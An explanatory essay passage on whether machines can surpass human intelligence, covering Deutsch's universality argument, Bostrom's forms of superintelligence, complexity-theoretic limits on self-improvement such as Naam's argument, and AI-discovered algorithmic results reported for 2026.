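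The fourth step has less support. Wiedermann proposes it as a thesis, based partly on Penrose's views. It sets only an upper limit, so he does not claim that people can solve every problem in Σ<sub>2</sub>. There is no good evidence that people can solve every instance of even one problem that a Turing machine can't. His own account of how mathematicians find proofs doesn't require that ability. He thinks they search known results for pieces to combine, and often find a method that works only for the theorem in front of them. An ordinary program can search that way too. Even if the thesis is right about people, it doesn't limit a machine that does better than they do.

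The conclusion depends on Wiedermann's definition, which counts a machine as superintelligent only if it can solve problems that the human mind could not solve even in principle. Given that definition, a much shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without Σ<sub>2</sub>, the hierarchy of minds or the busy beaver. By the simulation theorem, a program that rewrites itself can compute only what a Turing machine can, unless it has an uncomputable source of answers. A clerk with enough time and paper could compute the same things by rote.

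The conclusion doesn't follow on the usual definition, which concerns how well a system performs. Wiedermann himself expects future machines to solve the problems people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. Yampolskiy, who includes the argument in a list of obstacles to self-improvement, writes that an AI at the human level is unlikely to progress to higher levels of the hierarchy. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle how much better than people a machine could be at the same level.

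## If people and machines are both universal, can a machine be more intelligent?

A machine can be more intelligent than people even if both are universal. Universality is about what a system could work out with unlimited time and memory, while intelligence in the usual sense is how well it performs with the time and memory it has. Deutsch nevertheless argues that no AI will ever be fundamentally more intelligent than people, meaning that none will be capable of a type of thinking that is impossible for people even in principle. His argument is the most careful attempt to show that people and machines must be equals, and much of it is right.

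### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch published the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* as a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. People now make the same comparison about AI, and say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees or ants. Deutsch explained his reply more fully in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It goes roughly like this:

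1. The brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program.
2. The hardware of a brain and the hardware of any other thinking being therefore differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. All other differences are differences of software, and a person can in principle acquire any software that another being has.
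5. Therefore people can come to understand anything that an AI or an alien can understand.

Rees might answer that some ideas require a special kind of brain tissue, which aliens have and we don't. Deutsch responds that any part of a brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals, so an artificial device that calculated the right signals and chemical changes could do the same job. If somebody were born without the part of the brain needed to feel love, such a device would let them feel it. A device could also replace the part of the brain an alien uses to grasp alien physics.

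This response assumes that a computer can calculate what the tissue does. For an alien brain, that requires something like the physical Church-Turing thesis, which Deutsch helped to formulate. An AI on ordinary chips needs no such assumption, because a Turing machine can imitate the chips.

Deutsch claims that hardware limits people only in speed and memory. He does not say that we match machines in either. He told Patel that people die after a limited number of conversations, and that there are many instances of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe.

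### Running a program and explaining something

In the book, Deutsch also makes the bolder claim that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He calls a being with this ability a universal explainer. The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity* emphasises his view that a being has this ability either fully or not at all. On that view, an AI could not become a higher kind of explainer than a person.

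This claim doesn't follow from the theory of computation, though some of his followers think it does. According to Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, the universality of people "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis". But Deutsch himself told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone could change its neurons in enough detail to transfer the program. Ape brains are therefore universal computers too, or near enough, but Deutsch doesn't think that apes can explain anything. The ability to explain must come from the software, and universal hardware doesn't guarantee the right software.

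It is also possible to explain something without being able to compute it. Deutsch imagines that the laws of physics turn out to contain an uncomputable function. Physicists would call it f(x) and study its properties, though they couldn't calculate its values in general. The halting problem is a real example, because anyone who has followed the proof understands why no program solves it.

The different parts of Deutsch's position therefore have different kinds of support:

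| Claim | Support for it | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Brains are universal computers, apart from limits of time and memory | A patient person with paper can follow any Turing machine's table | A person could in principle carry out any AI program by hand |
| Hardware differs only in speed and memory | The claim above, plus the physical thesis for anything that isn't an ordinary computer | No being has a type of thinking that people could never reproduce |
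| People can extend their speed and memory | Paper and computers already help, and no known law of physics forbids going further | People might keep up with machines in the long run |
| People can explain whatever has an explanation | Deutsch's argument that the alternatives are bad explanations | No explanation is beyond people for ever |

The first claim is close to certain, because it needs only the easy converse of the Church-Turing thesis and not the thesis itself.

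The last claim is a conjecture. Deutsch calls it a philosophical theory and accepts that no experiment could prove it wrong. He argues that if people can't understand something even with unlimited speed and memory, then it has no explanation at all, and that believing in such things is like believing in the supernatural. He told Patel that anyone who declares a problem insoluble should explain why.

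That is a good reason to be suspicious when somebody declares that consciousness, say, will always be a mystery. But Deutsch leaves out the possibility that something has a good explanation which human minds, with their current software, are very unlikely to find. An explainer has to come up with the explanation, whereas a universal computer only has to run the program it is given. Deutsch would say that minds can improve their software, which is true, but then his claim is about what people could become.

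### A language model by hand

The most obvious objection is that real brains are finite, so none is strictly universal. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) likens Deutsch's reasoning to claiming that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable, even though they differ in speed and memory.

Deutsch told Patel, "When I say any, I don't really mean any," and then listed the limits of time and memory. He separates these from limits on what a system can compute at all, because otherwise, he argues, nobody could make sense of a universal computer. He also points out that people have extended their memory with pencil and paper for centuries, and attributes to Einstein the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

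The reply protects his claim about what people could do in principle. How much this leaves out is clearer with numbers. Suppose that someone wants to reproduce the output of a large language model by hand. The model produces its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it has 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, which are the numbers it uses in calculating each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. A year has about 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. At one operation a second, with no sleep and no mistakes, a token takes

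2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ (3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 6,300 years.

Someone finishing the first token today would have had to start about a thousand years before writing was invented. An answer of 100 words, or about 130 tokens, would take roughly 800,000 years. The parameters would fill half a million volumes of 400 pages, with 500 numbers on each page. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does the arithmetic for one token in 0.2 milliseconds.

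The person and the chip can compute the same functions, given enough time and paper, but an answer that takes 800,000 years comes too late to be useful.

### Following the steps is not understanding

Suppose the person finishes anyway, and the answer is a correct explanation in Hungarian of why a bridge collapsed. If the person knows neither Hungarian nor engineering, they will have learned nothing about the bridge. Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Philosophers still dispute whether the whole room understands Chinese, but most agree that the man doesn't.

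Being able to carry out a program by hand therefore doesn't prove that a person can understand its result. Deutsch can accept this because he thinks understanding depends on the software in a person's own mind and isn't the same as computing. But then, even if a brain could run the software of a superintelligence, somebody would still have to get that software into the brain, and the theory of computation doesn't explain how.

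In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern combines several of these objections in one example, an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks. Such an ant could "perhaps" understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed or ever will, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. Gwern also asks who taught the ant to use the notebooks well, and this may be the most serious problem.

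People are much better placed than the ant, since they can read, write and invent notations, but we can still ask where the understanding lies. A physicist who uses paper to keep track of a long calculation ends up understanding the important ideas, while the person simulating the language model can't say why any particular number matters. Many examples fall between these two. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody has all the cases in mind.

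Deutsch can answer this better with his imagined brain device than with Einstein's pencil. If the extra memory and processing were built into the brain and worked like the rest of it, there would be no reason to say that the understanding was outside the person, who would just have a larger mind. This answer seems right, but it applies only to people whose brains have been extended in this way.

### Can people extend their brains in time?

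Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains "arbitrarily and easily". Deutsch thinks adding hardware is easy in principle, since whatever makes a machine fast could make people fast too.

Connecting a brain to a computer may not be enough for people to keep up with machines. A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times a second. A person connected to a chip could calculate quickly, but their own thoughts would still travel through slow cells. To think a million times faster, they would have to replace most of those cells or move to a computer altogether. People would then have to become machines to keep up, and anyone who stayed as they were would fall behind.

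Deutsch's argument also puts no limit on how long this would take. It might be decades after the first superintelligence before anyone could extend a brain safely, and the machines would keep improving in the meantime. For each idea a machine has, some extension might let a person grasp it, even if the machine always has ideas that no living person can grasp. Similarly, an adult can't explain a mortgage to a three-year-old, although the child will understand it in time.

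Chimpanzees fit this description as well. By Deutsch's own account, someone could in principle rebuild an ape's brain to run a human mind, and the result would understand quantum theory. Rees's comparison is therefore weaker than it looks as a claim about permanent limits, but it still holds as a description of how far apart two minds can be in practice.

### Differences between people

Patel also asked how the theory deals with differences between people. He cited the US National Adult Literacy Survey, in which, by his figures, 21 to 24% of adults were at the lowest level. He described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they couldn't invent an algorithm for a quantum computer, he asked, wouldn't that refute the idea that people are universal explainers?

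Deutsch answered that a group that large can't have defective brains, so the difference must be in their software, by which he means their knowledge, interests and culture. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who makes podcasts about Deutsch's ideas and would like to speak Mandarin, but will never want to enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives, who had to emigrate a couple of generations ago, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. The survey gives him some support, since about a quarter of the lowest group were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English.

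Patel asked why, if these were choices, the same people would also choose badly paid jobs and low scores on intelligence tests. He thought it simpler to suppose they had less cognitive power. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes what Patel was trying to show. In a culture where every good job required Mandarin, Hall would have a menial one, and people might wrongly blame his brain.

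Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families. Their intelligence test scores correlate at about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and he thought inherited hardware explained this well. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that the scores might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that this treatment might depend on some unnoticed feature of the child's appearance that twins share. He added that genes can also supply software, which a person may later change.

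The last point is his best, because it allows for inheritance without giving up the theory. The unnoticed feature is much less convincing. Deutsch says in *The Beginning of Infinity* that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning you can't change its details without spoiling it, but an unknown feature that affects an unknown kind of treatment is very easy to vary.

The argument about machines doesn't depend on whether Deutsch or Patel is right about the twins. If Deutsch is right, people with nearly the same hardware differ enormously in what they can do because of their software. An AI with better software than any person's could then outperform everyone, even on hardware no faster than a brain. If Patel is right, better hardware could have the same effect. In either case, people are not equally good at physics, even though they are all universal.

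Patel also pressed Deutsch on animals. A cat that wants to get through a door may climb on a worktop and jump at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. Patel thought this looked like a limited form of creativity, and that human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a very sophisticated program from its genes, which was made for jumping on branches and happens to work on handles. He said that people telling a scary story round a campfire use a less sophisticated program, but they are creating something, which cats can't do. Even if he is right that there is a sharp line between those who can explain and those who can't, there could still be large differences among those who can. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025) accordingly treats intelligence as a continuum.

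### Machines of one class

Machines are a cleaner test than people because nobody disputes their computational class. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions from more than a hundred subjects. The best AI model in their paper answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on these questions with tools.

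The tools make the comparison a little uneven, but they are programs too, like the models, so the computability class stayed the same while the score rose about ninefold in under two years. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a system's universality about how well it will do in an exam.

Deutsch could reply that an exam with known answers tests knowledge, and that he never denied that machines can have more knowledge than people. He would probably continue as he did when Patel asked him about a neural network that learned from financial history and made a trillion dollars by trading. Deutsch credited the person who thought of building the network, just as one would credit the inventor of the paperclip and not the paperclip. He allowed that a network might work out chess for itself, but he said that most value in the economy comes from new ideas, such as the smartphone, and that the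 only machine that could have them is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human thought.

### What Deutsch says about language models

Deutsch has kept to this view as language models have improved. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he spoke publicly with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would convince him.

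The explanation matters as much to Deutsch as the theory. He said human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning someone else's instructions into output. A scientist sees a problem, guesses at explanations and criticises them. The AI proofs of 2026 would therefore not be enough on their own, because people had posed the questions. In another 2025 interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, he suggested that human creativity first evolved for taking in other people's cultural knowledge. Apes can copy a simple action, but they lose track once it serves a complex purpose. In July 2026 he led a discussion on "Limitations of the LLM [large language model] Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", listed in the programme for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*.

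Some of his followers go further. Hall made a series of videos arguing against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically, and others argue that making language models larger will never produce an explainer. They say a real AGI would be a person and our peer.

These views depend on a theory of what creativity is and don't follow from the universality of computers. Deutsch says that nobody yet knows how to program creativity. The views also narrow his original argument, because his claim that machines will not be fundamentally more intelligent than people is about AGIs. If language models are not AGIs, the claim doesn't apply to them, and he has given no reason why a system without motivations of its own could not do most intellectual work far better than people. Whether such a system chose the problem itself matters little when judging what it could do.

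### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Deutsch's argument affects them very differently.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a real one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Deutsch grants that machines may be faster than people, so he doesn't object to this form of superintelligence, though he hopes people will speed themselves up as well.

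A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Adding more minds helps a great deal with some tasks. If all eight billion people shared the language model's arithmetic perfectly, they would finish a token in 25 seconds, while one person would need 6,300 years. People are hard to recruit and coordinate, but somebody with enough chips can run a million copies of a program. Deutsch's argument allows for a collective superintelligence, which in his terms is again more speed and memory.

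A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom, like Rees, compares the difference with the one between people and other animals. He also mentions otherwise normal people who lack one ability, such as recognising tunes. All of us might similarly lack some useful abilities, and a machine might have them. Gwern quotes a similar suggestion from the mathematician Richard Hamming: "maybe computers have thoughts that people cannot think."

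Deutsch's argument challenges only this one of the three, and only its most extreme version. If he is right, people could eventually gain any ability through a suitable device or enough learning. Hamming compared thoughts that people can't think with wavelengths they can't see, and people have learned to detect those wavelengths with instruments. But somebody had to invent the instruments first. If a machine has an ability now that people might acquire in a century, it is qualitatively smarter than they are until they acquire it.

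Bostrom comes close to agreeing with Deutsch about the long run. He thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. He thinks this is also true of present-day people, as long as they can create some form of superintelligence. The two differ mostly because Bostrom is measuring what a system can do directly, as it is, while Deutsch is measuring what it could ever become able to do. If a machine took a day to find a theory that people could follow only after fifty years of study, the theory would be within human reach by Deutsch's standard, but the machine would still be far more intelligent than any physicist alive.

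## How much can improve while the computable functions stay the same?

A great deal can improve, because whether a function is computable doesn't depend on how long the computation takes. Two programs can compute the same function even if one needs half a minute and the other needs thirty years. Complexity theory studies such differences. It does set limits, but they are too narrow to show that machines can't improve very far. Some people argue that they do show this, because many problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra intelligence would hardly help.

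### Counting steps

Suppose a computer has to put a billion names in alphabetical order. A simple method finds each name's place by comparing it with every other name and counting how many come before it, which takes about n<sup>2</sup> comparisons for n names. Merge sort, which John von Neumann worked out in 1945, sorts the names into ordered pairs, then merges the pairs into ordered fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Each round goes through all the names once, and 30 rounds are enough, because 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion. The total is about n log n comparisons, where log n is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to n.

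For a billion names, n<sup>2</sup> is 10<sup>18</sup> and n log n is about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, so merge sort needs about 30 million times fewer comparisons. At a billion comparisons a second, it finishes in 30 seconds, while the simple method takes 32 years.

Complexity theory usually counts the steps a method takes on the slowest input of size n, and looks at how that count grows with n. It ignores constant factors, so a method that takes 100n<sup>2</sup> steps counts as no slower than one that takes n<sup>2</sup>. This makes the results independent of any particular computer, but leaves out much of what matters in practice.

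It has been proved that any method that sorts by comparing two items at a time needs a minimum number of comparisons in the worst case. A list of n names can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Sorting a billion names can therefore take at least 28.45 billion comparisons. Merge sort never needs more than 28.93 billion, so even a superintelligence could save less than 2% in the worst case by choosing its comparisons more cleverly.

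The machine could, however, sort without comparing items to each other. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that programs written for particular kinds of data, such as numbers, can sort them in time roughly proportional to n, because they use the digits directly. The lower bound applies only to sorting by comparison.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>5</sup> steps. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. In 3SAT, the standard example, the input is n basic statements and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each of which mentions at most three of the statements. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false meets all the conditions.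 It is easy to check a proposed combination, but the obvious way to find one is to try all 2<sup>n</sup> combinations.

3SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would lead to one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by one of its internal models. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noted that P ≠ NP was not among them, "and surely not for lack of trying". By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. VP ≠ VNP is a related statement about how many additions and multiplications are needed to calculate certain polynomials, and proving it doesn't settle P ≠ NP.

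Mathematicians have proved that some computable problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, such as determining which side can force a win from a given position in a version of chess played on an n × n board. We need a theorem like this to show that no machine will ever solve a problem quickly. An argument that relies on P ≠ NP or a stronger conjecture is no more certain than the conjecture.

### An optimal method that is useless

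In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single program that is, by the usual standard of the theory, as fast as any possible program for finding solutions that are easy to check. It works like this:

1. List all possible programs, each written as a string of bits.
2. Run them side by side, giving a program of L bits a fraction 1/2<sup>L</sup> of the computing time.
3. Whenever one of them prints a proposed solution, check it.
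4. Stop at the first solution that passes.

If the best program has L bits and takes t steps, including checking its answer, then Levin's search succeeds after about 2<sup>L</sup> × t steps. L doesn't depend on the input, so 2<sup>L</sup> is a constant factor, which complexity theorists ignore. If P = NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to 3SAT problems in polynomial time, whenever they exist.

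The constant is enormous. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but 2<sup>1000</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Yampolskiy considers using this kind of search to find improvements to a system's own code, and concludes that it is optimal in theory but not feasible in practice. An "optimal" method for all these problems has therefore existed since 1973, and nearly all the practical progress since then has come from reducing the constant, which the theory leaves out. A self-improving system could make the same kind of progress.

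Some functions don't have a fastest program at all. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there are computable functions for which every program has a vastly faster rival. The rival can be so much faster that when it takes t steps, the original takes at least 2<sup>t</sup>, for all but finitely many inputs. If the original needs 10<sup>30</sup> steps, the rival needs no more than about 100. Another program beats the rival in the same way, and so on without end. (Levin's search is no help here, because there is no quick way to check the answers.)

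Blum's theorem shows that self-improvement need not end at a perfect program, even on a single fixed task. But it gives little reason to expect endless improvement in practice, because Blum constructed the functions for the proof and they have no known use. In 1971 he also proved that, for any computable function, no algorithm can turn every program for it into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, even if such faster programs exist.

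Ordinary tools for speeding up code stop producing gains much sooner. Yampolskiy considers what happens when a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop getting faster. To improve further, a system has to come up with a different algorithm.

### Naam's argument

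The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam has argued from complexity that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. In an essay that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he writes that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Designing a mind might be one of them. If the work required grows with the square of the mind's intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice as much work, but this would only be enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the system that designed it. Naam concludes that this would not lead to runaway improvement.

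Gwern replies that a program would not need to design something worse than itself, because it could copy itself at almost no cost. A second essay by Naam avoids this problem. There, a system at level 1 can build one at level 2, and building a mind at level 2 is four times as hard as building one at level 1. If the work a system can do is proportional to its level, the successive levels are

1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7, …

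The levels approach 4 but never pass it. Naam emphasises that nothing in such a model grows without limit. Gwern objects that neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", needed unlimited growth. The important question is how far above the human level the process stops, and four times the designers' level would be very far. The model also gives every generation the same hardware, although an AI system that did its work well would probably get more.

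How fast improvement slows down is a matter for growth models. But Naam's argument is also an instance of a more general one, which Gwern reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent system faces are hard in the sense of complexity theory, like 3SAT.
2. Nobody can solve a hard problem unless it is small.
3. Therefore the best system can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
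4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. Even if there are many AI systems, their combined effect will be small.

### Ways round a hard problem

Gwern thinks the first premise confuses tasks with worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard if the route has to be exactly the shortest and the method has to work for every possible map. But people have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Computers also solve some planning problems by translating them into satisfiability problems with more than a million basic statements. A full truth table for one of these would have more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> lines, but the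 conditions have enough structure for a program to skip nearly all the lines.

People can also change the task. A warehouse robot may not see as well as a person, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor for it to read. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and AlphaFold now predicts most protein shapes without solving the exact physics.

The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold made a similar mistake when he wrote that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". In the same passage, he mentioned that programs already played chess and Go better than anyone. Gwern points out that these games are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant. The recent AI proofs of famous conjectures are also evidence against his claim.

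This seems to be a decisive reply to the first two premises, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence would always help. If a delivery company already has routes within 0.05% of the best, a superintelligent planner could hardly improve on them. Yampolskiy gives the cleaner example of checkers, which programs have completely solved, so no player can ever be better at it than they are.

The third premise leaves out constant factors. The person and the chip that both calculated a language model's token did the same arithmetic at vastly different speeds. A method whose running time grows faster with input size can still be quicker at every size anyone needs. The computer scientist Alan Perlis joked that for every polynomial-time algorithm, "there is an exponential algorithm that I would rather run". Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that P ≠ NP would limit brains as much as computers. To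 defeat people, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

Gwern disputes the fourth premise by arguing that small advantages often bring large rewards. For example, a horse that is a fraction of a second faster wins the whole prize. People have about 113 times as many brain cells as cats, and each additional cell presumably made less difference than the one before, but only people have travelled to the moon. The brain-cell example shows that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous effects, but not how large the effects of a further increase would be.

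Small advantages can also add up, which is Gwern's answer to the fifth premise. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. If we ignore draws, the standard formula gives the program about a 94% chance of winning a single game and a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

As for the sixth premise, AI systems are much easier to multiply than human experts. Producing a world champion at Go takes millions of child players and more than 15 years, while an equally good program only has to be copied onto another computer. Millions of copies of a human-level system could change the world without solving any problem that a person couldn't.

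### Where extra speed hardly helps

Part of Naam's argument still holds. The next table gives the largest problem that a computer can finish in 10<sup>18</sup> steps and in 10<sup>24</sup> steps. The chip from the last section would take about 17 minutes to run 10<sup>18</sup> steps, and a chip a million times as fast would run 10<sup>24</sup> steps in the same time.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n in 10<sup>18</sup> steps | Largest n in 10<sup>24</sup> steps |
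|---|---|---|
| n log n | about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | about 10<sup>22</sup> |
| n<sup>2</sup> | a billion | a trillion |
| n<sup>3</sup> | a million | 100 million |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 59 | 79 |

If a method takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a million-fold speed-up raises the largest n it can handle in a given time by only about 20, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Another million-fold speed-up would add about another 20.

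Modern encryption relies on this. A common type of cipher uses a 128-bit key. Trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys at 10<sup>15</sup> a second would take about 10<sup>16</sup> years, or 11 billion years at a million times that speed. Even a quantum computer, the most likely exception to the extended thesis, would only double the length of key that one can find by blind search. A superintelligence that wanted to read the messages would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency gets into computers in many ways without breaking the encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post and altering their hardware.

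Better methods can help a great deal with such problems, even when the number of steps still grows exponentially. By 2014, researchers had a method for 3SAT that takes about 1.308<sup>n</sup> steps, apart from smaller factors. With 10<sup>18</sup> steps, it can handle any problem with up to about 154 basic statements, compared with 59 for the truth table. A chip a million times faster would only get the truth table to 79. Yampolskiy therefore draws the wrong lesson when he writes that if P ≠ NP, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and that any improvement in them will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence.

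### Barriers that fell in 2026

Many arguments about hard problems depend on conjectures, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems refuted several that had seemed secure. Two of them concern problems from a first algorithms course. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n<sup>2</sup> and n<sup>3</sup> steps, respectively. After decades without much progress, computer scientists had adopted the hypotheses that no method could reduce either exponent by any fixed amount, however small.

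Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that take about n<sup>1.9992</sup> and n<sup>2.9995</sup> steps. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that it calculates only the entries needed. The authors had tried similar ideas with other matrix multiplication methods, without success.

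The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the ratio between the old and new step counts for 3SUM is

n<sup>2</sup> ÷ n<sup>1.9992</sup> = n<sup>0.0008</sup> ≈ 1.017,

so the new method saves less than 2%, even if we ignore the constant factors, which probably make it slower. To halve the number of steps, one would need a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers, while the observable universe contains only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

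The new algorithm may matter more for the other algorithms it leads to. Researchers had proved that many problems are at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths by showing how to translate one of those two into each of them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that such a translation is also an algorithm, so a single new idea speeds up many problems at once. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a different fast method for 3SUM and extended it to sums of any larger odd number of terms in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*.

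A more surprising result came on 26 October, when OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic refuted it as well. Under this 1999 hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve 3SAT must grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1. Aaronson explains in *My Christmas gift* that the number of steps in the new methods is 2 raised to a power of roughly n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

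*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends this to Turing machines that may guess, which are like the choice machines of 1936. An automatic machine can imitate one by trying every sequence of t two-way choices, but there are 2<sup>t</sup> such sequences. The paper proves that there is always a somewhat faster way.

However, nothing has changed for 3SAT problems that anyone could write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> basic statements and conditions. Anthropic's algorithm does better, but Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that neither it nor any similar method can speed up 3SAT in general with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> statements,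 and no computer could store even 2<sup>300</sup>.

The theory also needed only minor repairs. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990, which nobody has refuted. It allows the exponent of 2 to grow a little more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n<sup>0.99</sup>. They show that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with a small loss in the exponent.

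Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster only for inputs too large to occur in practice. In *What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth (2026) says that most of the recent AI algorithms seem to be galactic, but not all. One possible exception is a rumoured attack on elliptic-curve encryption, which is widely used. The attack might make it possible, though very expensive, to break some existing systems.

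These results show that a conjectured barrier is a poor basis for predicting what machines will never do. But an AI system can disprove a famous conjectured barrier without becoming able to solve any larger problem in practice.

### Limits that AI proved

In those two months, AI systems also proved new limits that apply to AI systems too. One concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. The direct method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps for n samples. James Cooley and John Tukey published a method in 1965 that takes about n log n, and for decades nobody knew if a faster one was possible. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the minimum for the standard type of calculation, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, is close to n times the square root of log n. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI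 Claims* (Maier, 2026) adds that this bound holds up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm.

For a billion samples, log n is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5. Constant factors aside, the 1965 method reduced the work by a factor of about 30 million, and no later method of this type can reduce it further by a factor of more than about 5.5. An AI system that keeps working on the Fourier transform will therefore run out of large improvements, however intelligent it becomes.

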